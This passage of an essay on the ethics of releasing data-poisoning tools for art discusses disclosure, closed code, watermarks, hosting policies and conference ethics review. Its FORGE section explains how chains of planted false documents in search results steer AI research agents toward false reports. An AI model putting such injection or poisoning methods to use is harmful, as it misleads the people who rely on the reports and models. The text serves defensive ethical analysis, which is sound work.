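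Pleimling and colleagues disclosed their 2026 results on image editors and released their code. This seems reasonable, since anyone can use a public image editor and withholding the code would have protected very few pictures.

### A procedure for researchers

Which parties to tell, and how much, depends on who can reduce the harm and what they need to know to do it. The waiting times below are reasonable starting points based on the cases above, but no study has tested them for poisoning.

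| What the researcher has | Whom to tell first | What to send | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in data collection, such as expired domains | Dataset maintainers and makers of download programs | Full details and a working fix | 90 days |
| A new attack with no protective use | Large model developers and a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute | Full details and examples for testing filters | 90 days, even if some don't respond |
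| A new protective tool | Large model developers and dataset maintainers | What it does to a model and how owners will mark their refusal | 30 days before releasing the program |
| A way to remove a protection | The toolmaker, then artists within a week | Paper and code to the toolmaker; a general warning to artists | 30 days before publishing the method |

The more harm a protective tool could do to bystanders, the more detail researchers should give developers before publishing it. If the worst result is that a model draws a cat instead of a dog, developers can manage without a ready-made detector. But they need a way to detect the poison before the tool's release if a poisoned model could give dangerous medical advice. Researchers shouldn't release a tool that such a warning would make useless.

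Some circumstances justify changing the dates. If attackers are already using the method, a week's notice is probably enough. If a maintainer is close to finishing a fix, waiting a couple of extra weeks does little harm. A company's wish for more time doesn't justify a delay by itself, particularly when nobody is working on a fix.

The first message should state the publication date, so that publication doesn't depend on getting a reply. If nobody answers within two weeks, the researcher should try a second contact and then a coordinator such as CERT. If the toolmaker can't be found, artists' associations and sites such as Cara can pass the warning on to artists. On the stated date, the researcher should publish the finding and list whom they contacted, when, and what each said. They may still have good reason to withhold the code, but that decision should depend on what attackers could do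 with it, not on whether the toolmaker replies.

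## Choosing what to release and to whom

After warning the affected parties, a researcher can publish some parts of a project and hold back others. The Glaze team, for example, published a paper, released a free program, kept its source code private and runs a service for invited artists. Each part helps different people and gives attackers something different, so the researcher needs to decide on each one separately.

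### What each form of release adds

| What to release | Who gains most | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Other researchers, and developers who build filters | The method, which a programmer still has to turn into software |
| Source code | People who test or improve the tool | A working version whose limits the attacker can remove |
| Finished program | Artists who don't program | A working version that takes little skill, with its limits in place |
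| Hosted service | Artists without a powerful computer | The same as the program, until the operator refuses or cuts off the user |
| Poisoned data | Researchers who test filters | Poison that is ready to upload, and examples for training a removal tool |
| Poisoned models | Researchers who look for hidden faults | A damaged model to pass off as a sound one |

Makers of protective tools must worry about two kinds of attacker. One wants to damage a model that bystanders use, and the other wants to strip the protection from artists' pictures. A free program gives the first kind of attacker most of what they need, even if its source code isn't released.

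A hosted service gives its makers the most control, but it is expensive and slow. The Glaze team set up WebGlaze after learning that many artists work on phones and tablets and that few own a powerful graphics card. The team uses research grants to rent Amazon servers for it. In July 2024, Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next* reported that the team checked every request to confirm that the person was human and to keep out bad actors. Hundreds of requests arrived each day through Instagram and Twitter, and many artists waited weeks or months. The team answered the oldest messages first, so anyone who sent a reminder moved to the back of the queue.

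This vetting does little to prevent misuse, because anyone the team turns away can download Glaze instead. Vetting would matter more for Nightshade if the team offered that tool only as a service, because the team could then refuse to poison a company's name, or notice that one account had submitted 300 pictures of the same product. But if the 250,000 people who downloaded Nightshade in its first five days had each treated ten pictures, at 94 seconds per picture, the servers would have needed about 65,000 GPU-hours. Artists would also have had to send their unpublished work to somebody else's computer. The Glaze program runs offline and sends no art back, which protects privacy but keeps its makers from seeing how people use it.

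### The dispute over closed source

On its University of Chicago page, the Glaze team says it kept the code closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed to defeat one particular tool. That reason applies to people who want to remove the cloak Glaze adds to images, but not to people who want to misuse the tool, since they can run the program without seeing its code.

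The usual objection to keeping code secret goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The owner of a leaked key can choose another, but an artist can't replace the cloak Glaze added to a picture on copies that other people have saved. If Glaze depended on secret code, one leak could expose every cloaked picture that artists had already posted.

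The team says that Glaze changes each picture differently and that an attacker who doesn't know the change will have difficulty undoing it, which would make the change something like a key. If this variation provides most of the protection, publishing the code should do little to help an attacker.

Several attacks have already succeeded against tools with closed code. Hönig and colleagues had only the finished program for Glaze, but their best method doesn't need any tool's code. It adds random noise to a picture and then runs it through an ordinary AI upscaler. LightShed and GLEAN learned from pictures treated with the public programs. Closed code may have discouraged other attacks, but there is no way to know how many.

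Some experimental evidence favours secrecy. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) studied attackers who prepare misleading inputs on their own model and then use them against someone else's. Both sides could choose a model with or without a defence. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better when their choice matched the defender's, so defenders could gain by hiding whether their model has a defence.

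This supports the Glaze team only weakly. A defender can keep a model on its own server, whereas artists publish their altered pictures and the team gives the program to anyone who wants it. Glaze is more like the copy protection on films and music, where secrecy is still common because the people the product is meant to restrain already have it, and secrecy can at least delay them.

Closed code also makes outside testing harder. A tester with only the program can't try its components separately or easily tell whether a failure comes from the method or from one setting. Closed code is somewhat less convenient for artists, too. In the KDE forum thread *Add a Glaze/Nightshade Filter to Krita?*, a user of the free painting program Krita wanted both tools built into it but considered their closed code the biggest obstacle. Neither tool has a Linux version.

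A reasonable compromise would be to keep the code closed but give it to a few independent testers before each major release. The testers must be free to publish unfavorable results. A recipient could leak the code, but the team would learn about weaknesses before artists posted another few million pictures.

### LightShed: code on request

The code of a tool that removes protection from art directly helps people who want to train on that art. According to the LightShed project page, researchers can request the code by email using a form, and the team grants access only for research. The team told the University of Cambridge that it meant LightShed as a call for better protection rather than an attack on the existing tools.

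The access terms suit that goal. A researcher can test a new cloak against the real program, while someone who wants to remove cloaks from stolen art must first explain their request to a university. A large company could read the paper and train its own version, so the terms mostly hinder people with less skill or patience. A form also can't stop a recipient from sharing the code, although it leaves a record of who received it.

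Some people who aren't researchers also have good reasons to use a detector. A dataset maintainer may want to find and exclude protected pictures, and an artists' association may want to check whether a cloak still works. The LightShed team could offer them a hosted detector that identifies protected pictures but doesn't remove the protection. The team would need to limit how many pictures each user can check, because an attacker could otherwise keep adjusting poisoned pictures until the detector missed them.

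### FORGE: an attack without its documents

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided their release of FORGE, an attack on deep research agents, more finely. These agents are AI programs that split a question into subtasks, search the web for each one and write a long report. FORGE puts false documents among the search results and does not alter the agent's training.

Each false document starts from an uncontroversial claim and argues step by step to a false one. Later documents cite the conclusions of earlier ones, so the set looks like several sources that agree. In one example, the documents lead an agent to report that mainstream magnetic fusion has failed and that a technique called sonofusion is becoming dominant.

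The researchers measured the damage by extracting 30 claims from each report and calculating

PRISM = Σ *w*(*c*) over the infected claims / Σ *w*(*c*) over all the claims

where a claim *c* is infected if it matches one in the false documents. The weight *w*(*c*) ranges from 4 for a fact that a reader can check to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic. The weights are the researchers' own choice. With five false documents per question, the score averaged 26.4% over 25 questions. The test ignored how much search engines trust different sites, so the attack would probably do worse on the real web.

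FORGE evidently does much of its damage by changing what the agent decides to look up. In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the list of subtasks to one from a run with one false document. The score stayed at 14.1% when they added four more false documents to the search results. When they used the list from a five-document run instead, the score rose to 22.8%, even with only one false document in the results. The proposed defence reminds the agent of the original question each time it plans new subtasks. On ten questions, this reduced the score from 38.5% to 18.3% and improved the quality of the reports.

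Pan and colleagues share their evaluation code, the metric, the overall results and the defence. They withhold the optimised false documents, the scripts that build them and any tools for putting them on the live web. The appendix contains only simplified versions of the prompts.

Most of this division makes sense. Defenders need to know that the planning step is weak, and they can add the reminder without retraining a model. The 125 false documents would be useful mainly to someone who wanted to post them. Withholding the scripts probably protects less, because an attacker could rebuild the scripts fairly quickly from the procedure the paper explains, in which a person chooses the false story and its steps, a language model drafts the documents, and a person checks them.

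Other researchers, however, can't test a new defence on the same documents. This matters because Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could get round their own defence by wording the documents to match the original question. Giving the documents to researchers on request, as the LightShed team does with its code, would allow such tests with little extra risk.

### Limits built into the program

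A finished program can leave out some of what its method allows. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* describes one partial limit. Nightshade analyzes the picture and suggests a one-word tag for the concept to poison, which the user can correct. The guide lists settings for the poison's strength and the computing time, but none for choosing the false concept the model should see instead. The poison is strongest when all the pictures of a concept change in the same way, so if one artist's cars look like cows to the model, other artists' cars should too.

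This keeps a casual user from deciding what a rival's product will turn into. But the user still chooses which concept to spoil, and the guide recommends specific tags, such as "supergirl" instead of "girl". A brand name might also work as a tag. A stricter program could accept only tags from a list of everyday objects and art styles. Most artists would lose little, though someone who draws a well-known character might want to use the character's name.

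A cap on strength protects bystanders less, because stronger poison leaves more visible marks, which already gives artists a reason to keep the setting low, and an attacker can make up for a cap by altering more pictures. A rule that people may alter only their own work is even harder to enforce, because a program on someone's computer can't verify who drew a picture. The operator of a hosted service could at least ask for a link to the artist's portfolio.

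Anyone who reimplements the paper can leave out all of these limits. Shan and colleagues' method works with any pair of concepts, and its cap on visible changes is a single number in a formula. Limits in the program still matter for attackers who can't write their own version, and the record of public hacking tools suggests that there are many such attackers. But their number will fall as AI gets better at writing code from a paper's description, as Claude did for *Homeopathic Learning*.

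Restrictions that come from the method itself last longer than limits added in code. Nobody can use Nightshade's pixel changes to put false advice into a medical chatbot's training text, and a style cloak does little damage to a base model even if someone rewrites the program. A researcher who worries about the worst use should therefore look for a narrower method before adding limits to a broad one. Reviewers should give little weight to a limit that an attacker can remove by deleting a line of code.

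### Should artists label poisoned pictures?

The Nightshade guide generally advises artists not to mark pictures as "Nightshaded" on social media or in their galleries, because model trainers would easily identify the pictures and filter them out. This advice is right if the artist wants the poison to damage a model, but if she only wants companies to leave her pictures alone, filtering achieves that.

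Leaving out the label also puts students and small developers at the greatest risk, because a large company can find most altered pictures without it.

A label might deter more companies than hidden poison does. An artist can put "these pictures may damage AI models" on her whole gallery, including pictures she hasn't altered, and a cautious company would have to check or avoid all of them. A company might instead ignore the warning, clean the pictures and train on them anyway, but if it has a good detector it could do that without the label too.

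Artists should therefore label their galleries, although they needn't say which pictures they have altered, except to licensed buyers.

### A hidden mark with a mathematical guarantee

A written label can get lost when someone copies a picture. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) propose marking the picture itself with a hidden watermark that only people with a secret key can detect.

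In their example, a company called Alice publishes video frames from car cameras, altered so that a model learns almost nothing useful from them. A research lab, Bob, signs an agreement and receives the key and a program. Bob checks for the mark and then removes the poison. Chad downloads the same frames without permission and ends up with a useless model because he has no key.

A computer stores a picture *x* as a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1. The key ζ is another list of *d* numbers. The detector multiplies each number in the picture by the matching number in the key and adds the results to get a score, ζᵀ*x*. In an ordinary picture, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. To embed the mark, Alice chooses *q* of the picture's numbers and shifts each by at most ε in the direction that raises the score. Each shift is too small to see, but together they add up to about *q*ε.

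One key can serve a whole dataset. If a third party adds the mark after the poison, the theorem requires

*q* > (2/ε) √(2*d* ln(1/ω))

With high probability in a large dataset, a share of at least 1 − 2ω of the pictures then score above *q*ε/2 with the mark and below *q*ε/4 without it, so a detector can put its threshold between those two values. The poisoner can instead add the mark and the poison together, using separate numbers for each. This generally needs a shorter mark on large pictures, but a mark that is too long leaves no room for the poison.

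The researchers tested this on small pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, each with 3,072 numbers. The table below covers a kind of poison that makes data useless for training. Low accuracy means the poison works, and random guessing among the ten categories would be right 10% of the time. The detection score is the chance that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one.

| Numbers changed by the mark | Accuracy, mark added later | Detection, mark added later | Accuracy, mark built in | Detection, mark built in |
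|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.7% | 0.781 | 10.0% | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 11.4% | 0.950 | 9.4% | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 0.999 | 10.0% | 1.000 |
| 3,000 | 10.0% | 1.000 | 91.8% | 1.000 |

The built-in mark worked well up to 2,000 numbers. At 3,000, it left only 72 for the poison, and the model learned normally.

These are good results, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. With ε = 8/255, as in this test, and ω = 5%, the formula requires about 8,650 changed numbers, more than such a small picture has. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels would need about 138,000 of its 786,000 numbers changed, which is feasible. Zhu and colleagues tested image classifiers, so it is unknown whether the scheme would work with Glaze or Nightshade. The guarantee applies only to the picture as Alice published it, and cropping or heavy editing could weaken the mark.

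The larger problem is who gets the key. Bob already has an agreement with Alice, who could tell him that the frames contain poison. The mark helps him if the files later lose their documentation. A student who finds the frames in a web crawl has no key and gets no warning. If Alice published the key, both the student and Chad could check the frames. The scheme is therefore useful for tracking licensed data, but bystanders still need a public label.

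### What GitHub and Hugging Face allow

Researchers usually share code on GitHub, and models and datasets on Hugging Face. GitHub's current rules grew out of a dispute in March 2021, when a researcher uploaded attack code for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software that Chinese state-sponsored groups were already using to break into servers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code and was widely criticized. The Hacker News' *GitHub Updates Policy to Remove Exploit* (2021) links the later policy change to that criticism. GitHub consulted its users for a month and announced new rules that June. Its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) said the company wanted to welcome dual-use security research.

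Under its current policy on malware and exploits, GitHub allows dual-use code and assumes that people post it with good intentions. It bans using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malicious programs. If abuse becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict a particular copy, usually by requiring visitors to log in, and owners can appeal. GitHub also recommends, but doesn't require, that researchers describe any harmful content in the project's README and provide a contact for complaints. Researchers should do both. GitHub considers npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, a place to install and run code rather than study it, so researchers shouldn't expect the same tolerance there.

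A poisoning program published for research or for artists fits these rules fairly well. The technical harms that GitHub lists include downtime, data loss and overconsumption of resources, and a model that draws dogs badly isn't an obvious example of any of them. A crawler trap comes closer because it deliberately wastes a crawler's resources, though it also has a defensive purpose. Filling GitHub with faulty code for AI companies to collect, as Slopinator makes possible, is much harder to defend because it uses the site to deliver the poison. GitHub's general policy also restricts excessive automated bulk activity.

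Hugging Face leaves more to its own judgement. It may act case by case against models and datasets outside the categories its policy lists, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy, as quoted there, restricts malicious code and content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". ConductAtlas also says that Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and that users can complain about a decision.

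A poisoned model could fall under Hugging Face's ban on content designed to damage systems, but the company's past decisions suggest that honest labelling matters a great deal. It disabled the copy of PoisonGPT uploaded under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name, but not the copy under Mithril's own name. Researchers should use their own names, state exactly what fault they planted and require people to request access if the fault could hurt someone.

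Researchers shouldn't rely on Hugging Face to warn users. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes in its guide *Hugging Face* that the company Protect AI scans models on the site for malicious code. The scan looks for dangerous software in the files, so it would probably miss a false fact in a model's weights.

### Duties after release

A toolmaker who tells artists that a program protects them should keep checking whether it does. Some updates only keep the program running. Nightshade came out on 18 January 2024, and the latest version listed in The Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) is a bug fix for Mac computers from that April, more than a year before LightShed. Glaze 2.2 added support for new graphics cards, according to The Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade*. Artists may take a new version number to mean stronger protection, so toolmakers should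 state in the release notes whether protection has changed.

The Glaze team already gives some useful warnings. Its website says that Glaze is not a permanent solution, and the Nightshade download page tells artists whose style someone might imitate not to post pictures treated only with Nightshade. The American Genius quotes Nightshade's website as saying that the tool is "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of time". But general warnings don't tell an artist what to do when a particular attack appears. Glaze already checks the team's servers for updates, so the team could use that check to warn artists about each new attack and say which versions and kinds of art it affects.

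Withdrawal is the last resort, and it works best for a hosted service, which the operator can switch off. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave the original uploaders a short time before removing the models. The announcement spurred users to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. A toolmaker who withdraws a program because people are misusing it should therefore remove it first and explain afterwards.

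Toolmakers should decide before release what would make them withdraw a program. One reason would be evidence that people are using it against hospitals or public figures. Another would be the appearance of a filter that large companies can use but small developers can't, because the poisoned pictures would then harm mainly the small developers. Withdrawing the program doesn't remove the poisoned pictures already online, so its makers should publish a free detector at the same time to help small developers find those pictures and leave them out.

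## Answering conference reviewers and ethics committees

Reviewers usually see a poisoning tool after its makers have designed it, tested it and decided what to release. They can't undo a careless live test, but they can reject the paper or ask for changes to the release. Authors therefore have to explain their earlier decisions in writing, often in a page or less, to people who may never have thought about protective poisoning.

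The rules differ between conferences and change almost every year. USENIX required an ethics section at its security conference in 2025 and 2026. In its preliminary call for 2027, it strongly recommends one but doesn't require it. A team that finishes a tool this winter could register a paper there by 19 January 2027 and submit it a week later.

### What the conferences ask for

The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, read 99 of these conferences' calls for papers, going back to 1998. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, NDSS in 2015, and the other two in 2017. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022, partly because of the flawed Linux patches.

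A conference ethics committee normally sees only the papers that ordinary reviewers flag. One or two members read the paper, question the authors through the submission website and make a recommendation to the programme chairs, who run the review and make the final decision. CCS has no central committee and leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

The table also covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, where many poisoning papers appear.

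| Conference and year of the rule | What authors write | Who checks it | Rejection on ethical grounds | Code for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 (preliminary) | Ethics appendix recommended; open-science appendix compulsory | All reviewers, and USENIX's ethics committee | Yes | Authors share it or explain why not; "adversarial risk" can be a reason |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Compulsory ethics field on the submission form; ethics section in the final paper | Research ethics committee, for flagged papers | Yes | Sharing strongly encouraged; makers of new attacks or tools should discuss harmful uses |
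| NDSS 2027 | Optional ethics section | Ethics review board, for flagged papers | Yes, whatever the scientific merit | Sharing strongly encouraged after acceptance |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Ethics section after the main text | Track chairs | Yes | The paper template has an open-science section |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Compulsory checklist, with questions on social impact and safeguards | Ethics reviewers, for flagged papers | Yes, in extreme cases | Sharing optional; risky data and models need safeguards |
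| ICML 2025 | Impact statement; a standard sentence is enough if there is nothing to discuss | Reviewers, who can flag a paper | Chairs decide on flagged papers | Sharing optional |
| ICLR 2026 | Promise to follow its code of ethics; optional statement of up to a page | Reviewers, who can flag a paper | Chairs decide on flagged papers | Sharing optional |

Conferences differ on when authors should report a vulnerability to the responsible parties. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX expected authors to do so before submitting the paper, unless they gave convincing reasons for waiting. IEEE S&P strongly recommends reporting before submission but allows authors until the rebuttal deadline, when they answer the first reviews.

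USENIX can also accept a paper on condition that a committee member, called a shepherd, approves final changes. IEEE S&P has no conditional acceptance, so authors can't count on fixing a weak ethics discussion afterwards.

### USENIX's stakeholder analysis

The most detailed instructions are the ones USENIX wrote for 2026. CCS adopted them for its own 2026 conference, and USENIX still recommends them for 2027. By default, authors work through these steps:

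1. List everyone the research could affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself.
2. Describe how the experiments may have affected each of them, and how publication might affect them now and later.
3. Consider the ethical principles that apply to each.
4. Identify two kinds of harm. Some are tangible, such as lost money. Others are violations of rights, which count even if nobody loses anything. The Linux maintainers who unknowingly took part in an experiment suffered some of both.
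5. Explain what the team did to reduce each harm, and which harms remain.
6. Justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it.

The principles come from the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethics for medical and behavioural research, to computing. Hantke and colleagues trace the Menlo Report to disputes among network researchers over botnets, groups of hijacked computers. One dispute was whether a researcher may infiltrate a botnet to study it when the computers' owners know nothing about the study.

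| Principle | What it asks of researchers | A question for a poisoning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protect those who can't | Did the users of a damaged model agree to any of this? |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm, and weigh the likely benefits against the likely harms | Do artists gain more than users lose? |
| Justice | Share the benefits and burdens fairly | Does most of the damage fall on small developers who can't filter their data? |
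| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and accept responsibility | Can artists lawfully post the altered pictures, and have the toolmakers said publicly what the pictures do? |

USENIX's 2025 guidelines link beneficence to judging an act by its consequences, and respect for persons to protecting individual rights. The two can conflict, as they did in the case of the implant that nobody could repair. A poisoning tool might save artists far more money than it costs the users of damaged models, but those users never agreed to bear that loss. USENIX doesn't rank the two principles, but it asks authors to explain which one they followed and why, and to state any assumptions about how likely each outcome is.

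USENIX also tells authors not to make a decision first and then look for an argument to support it. Authors often write the ethics analysis just before a deadline, after a year of work, which makes this advice hard to follow. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors may neglect ethics because they don't realise their work raises ethical questions. A team building a poisoning tool should draft the analysis before its first experiment, when it can still change the design if the analysis reveals a problem.

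### Sharing results while holding back an attack

USENIX also wants other researchers to be able to check a paper's results. For 2026, it required authors to provide their code, data and models when they submitted the paper, or to explain why they couldn't. One acceptable reason was to prevent misuse of an attack "before defenses are deployed".

That reason doesn't suit a protective tool, whose makers hope nobody deploys a defence against it. The 2027 call uses the broader phrase "adversarial risk", which could cover both someone who wants to damage a model and someone who wants to strip an artist's protection. Authors should say which they mean, because withholding code may hinder only one of them.

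Under USENIX's 2026 call for artifacts, if reviewers disagreed with the authors' explanation for withholding something, the authors had to share the material or the paper would not be published. They could control access to the sensitive parts but had to publish everything else. A team with a poisoning tool could therefore publish its test scripts and measurements, and give the program that makes the poison only to researchers who ask for it.

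For 2027, USENIX asks authors to show reviewers even the material they won't publish, if at all possible. Reviewers must keep it confidential, but some may work for companies that the tool targets. IEEE S&P's 2027 committee, for example, includes people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research.

The usual conflict-of-interest rules cover colleagues, recent co-authors and funders, but not reviewers who work for a company the tool targets. The USENIX chairs may also remove a declared conflict they consider illegitimate, such as one based only on competition. Authors who are worried about such reviewers should explain the problem to the chairs in advance, and perhaps ask for reviewers from universities.

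### How well ethics review works

Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues studied 1,154 security papers from 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers for *Ethics in Security Research* (2025). Authors who discussed ethics mostly reported approval from an ethics board, protection of human participants or disclosure of flaws. Few weighed harms against benefits, although this matters most for a dual-use tool. The interviewees wanted to do ethical research but often relied on instinct and earlier papers, and struggled to identify whom their research might affect.

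Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 people, half of them senior researchers, many of whom had chaired a conference or an ethics committee. More than half said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. But junior researchers described copying from other papers or having a language model write the section. The interviewees volunteered and probably cared about ethics more than most, so copying may be more common among researchers overall.

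USENIX's first attempt to require an ethics section went badly. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first of its two submission rounds for 2025, mainly because of missing ethics sections. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the chairs' totals of 350 administrative rejections among 2,385 submissions (14.7%) over the whole year, with 245 of the rejections in the first round. The available figures make the 20% plausible but don't show how many of the rejections were due to ethics.

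For 245 papers to be more than 20% of the first round, that round must have had fewer than

245 / 0.20 = 1,225 submissions

This is slightly more than half of the year's total, so the claim is probably right. But the 245 include papers that broke any submission rule, such as those on anonymity or page limits. A missing section also doesn't mean the research was unethical. The figure shows that many authors missed a new rule, but it doesn't measure the share of security papers that failed an ethics review.

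USENIX then told authors to put ethics and open science in separate sections with fixed titles. Administrative rejections fell to 105 in the second round. The clearer instructions may have helped, although by then most authors had probably heard about the first-round rejections.

Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions. USENIX has made it optional for 2027. Its chairs expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to concentrate on those with new or substantial risks. That would save a lot of pointless writing about harmless work. But one interviewee said that the worst ethical problems come from papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them, and such authors are probably the most likely to skip an optional section.

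The committees have a similar weakness, because they depend on other reviewers to notice a problem. One interviewee suggested random checks, and Hantke and colleagues recommend considering them if committees can't read every paper. Rejection by one of the four leading conferences doesn't always keep a paper out of the others. One interviewee had seen one conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

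A conference can also publish a controversial paper with a warning on its first page. Some interviewees liked the openness of this practice. Others thought it would encourage researchers to break the rules when they expect impressive results, and pointed out that free copies posted elsewhere often lack the warning. A warning would do little to protect bystanders from a poisoning tool, because most people who download the tool will never read the paper.

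### How poisoning papers fared

IEEE S&P publishes each accepted paper with a short meta-review, which gives the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The 2024 meta-review of Nightshade lists no ethical concerns, although the paper presents an attack that can spoil the pictures ordinary users generate.

The reviewers may still have raised the question privately and accepted the answer. Under the 2027 rules, a shepherd removes a concern from the meta-review if the authors have dealt with it, and something similar may have happened with Nightshade. But later toolmakers can't learn from the meta-review how the committee weighed artists' interests against those of bystanders, and even two sentences on this would have been useful.

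Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees about publishing a separate summary of each paper's ethics discussion. Junior researchers rated the idea 4.1 out of 5 on average, and senior ones 3.7. The sceptics worried about the extra work and about revealing sensitive details, such as a minor breach of the law. Neither problem seems serious for a paper like Nightshade, whose method and program were already public.

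The NeurIPS checklist has a different gap, because its question about safeguards covers the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse but doesn't cover methods. Two poisoning papers from 2025 answered "NA" (not applicable). That can be an honest answer, since a team can describe a new attack in full without releasing any data or model. The method may still help an attacker more than a small poisoned model would.

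Authors should discuss misuse under the NeurIPS checklist's broader question about social impact. NeurIPS suggests there that they could publish a defence along with an attack. For a protective tool, that defence could be a detector that helps developers leave altered pictures out of their training data, although authors should admit that it might also help someone remove the protection.

A 2026 USENIX requirement is more useful here. Every paper on the security of machine learning had to include a threat model, which describes the attacker, the parts of the system under attack, and how general and practical the attack is. In a protective-poisoning paper, the "attacker" is the artist. Reviewers could ask for a second threat model in which the attacker is somebody with a grudge against a company. It would take perhaps half a page and would show which parts of the tool the authors had considered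 only from the artist's side.

### Misconduct outside the paper

Reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper, so they can't take the authors' other conduct into account. In December 2024, NeurIPS gave a best paper award to *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, which presents a method for generating images. Its first author was a former ByteDance intern. The company had already dismissed the intern and was suing for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million US dollars), alleging that the intern had tampered with code to disrupt its training runs.

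An anonymous open letter urged the research community to reconsider the award. NeurIPS said its award committees had judged the papers on scientific merit without considering authorship.

That rule is sensible for accepting papers, because reviewers can't investigate what happened inside a company and an employer suing an author isn't a neutral source. An award is different because it also honours the people who receive it. A conference could delay an award while a court or university investigates a serious accusation, without deciding whether the accusation is true.

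The Linux study was easier to judge because the conduct at issue was the experiment the paper described. For 2026, USENIX asked authors to attest that they had done their research ethically and that their plans after publication were ethical. That statement would cover a poisoning team's live tests and its release of the program, but not sabotage in an unrelated project. In both situations, it would still help reviewers to ask who owned the computers, data and models that the team altered, and whether the owners agreed.

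### An ethics statement for an invented tool

Suppose a university team submits the following statement to USENIX. The tool, Bramble, and all the numbers are invented.

> Bramble is a free program for textile designers. It alters pictures of a pattern so that an image generator trained on them draws that kind of pattern wrongly. In tests, 50 altered pictures were enough to make a model draw stripes when users asked for paisley, about half as many as earlier tools needed. The work affects designers, companies that train image generators, people who use the generators, and the research team. Of 40 designers the team interviewed, 31 had lost work to AI-generated patterns. If 2,000 designers use Bramble and each keeps $300 of income a year, they will gain $600,000 a year. Users of a poisoned model may get the wrong pattern. The team expects this to happen 100,000 times a year and to cost users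 5 cents each time, or $5,000 in total. Misuse is unlikely to increase, because similar tools are already public. The team trained poisoned models only on its own computers and deleted them afterwards. A student also put 20 altered pictures on a public website for two weeks to see whether crawlers would collect them, and then took them down. The university's ethics board approved the interviews. The team will inform four large AI companies once the conference accepts the paper. Anyone will be able to download the program, but the team will withhold the source code because of adversarial risk. The team decided to do the research and publish it because the benefits far exceed the harms.

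This statement is better than many real ones. The team gave numbers that a reader can dispute, kept its poisoned models private, and told reviewers about the live test. A careful reviewer would still find several problems.

The team contradicts itself about misuse. It presents Bramble as an advance because the tool needs half as many pictures as earlier ones, then argues that Bramble won't help attackers because earlier tools exist. But attackers also benefit from needing fewer pictures. The reviewer should ask the team to estimate separately how much the paper and the program would help attackers beyond what they can already do.

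The estimate of benefits is weak. The interviews show that designers have lost income, but they don't show that Bramble would recover any of it, and the team didn't test the tool against a filter or an ordinary image editor. However, Bramble would only need to save each designer $2.50 a year to outweigh $5,000 of harm, so if that harm figure were right, even a very poor tool would be worth releasing.

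The main problem is that the harm figure covers only wrong patterns. If Bramble accepts any picture and any word, somebody could use it on pictures of pills or road signs. The team could limit the program to a list of pattern names, which would barely limit designers. It would also give the team a better reason to withhold the source code, since a user with the code could delete the list. In the current statement, the team doesn't say which attacker it fears, and anyone can already misuse the finished program.

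The team's list of affected groups omits students and small developers, who may train on the pictures without any filter, and other designers, who may want a generator that draws paisley correctly. The team lists itself but doesn't mention the student who posted the pictures and could face a legal complaint. USENIX expects teams to consider whether their most junior members were free to refuse such a task.

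The live test was unnecessary, because harmless pictures would have shown equally well whether crawlers visit the site. The 20 pictures probably did no damage, since the team needed 50 in its own tests, but crawlers may have kept copies after the student took the originals down. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then advise others on how to avoid it, so the reviewer should ask whether the team had thought of the safer test. The team should also publish fingerprints of the 20 pictures so that developers can find and remove them. The ethics board approved only the interviews, so its approval doesn't justify the live test.

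The warning to companies would come too late. USENIX's 2026 guidelines call for disclosure before submission or a convincing reason to wait, and the team gives none. The team could argue that Bramble doesn't exploit a flaw in any particular company's product, but it has to make that argument. It should also warn the maintainers of public datasets, who can reach small developers more easily than the team can.

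Finally, the team decides everything by adding up money, but users of a poisoned model haven't agreed to lose even 5 cents. The team should give the reasonable answer that a wrong pattern is a trivial harm and users can easily switch to another generator, and should admit that this answer wouldn't hold for pictures of pills. It should also justify the research and the publication separately, since it could have done the research without publishing it.

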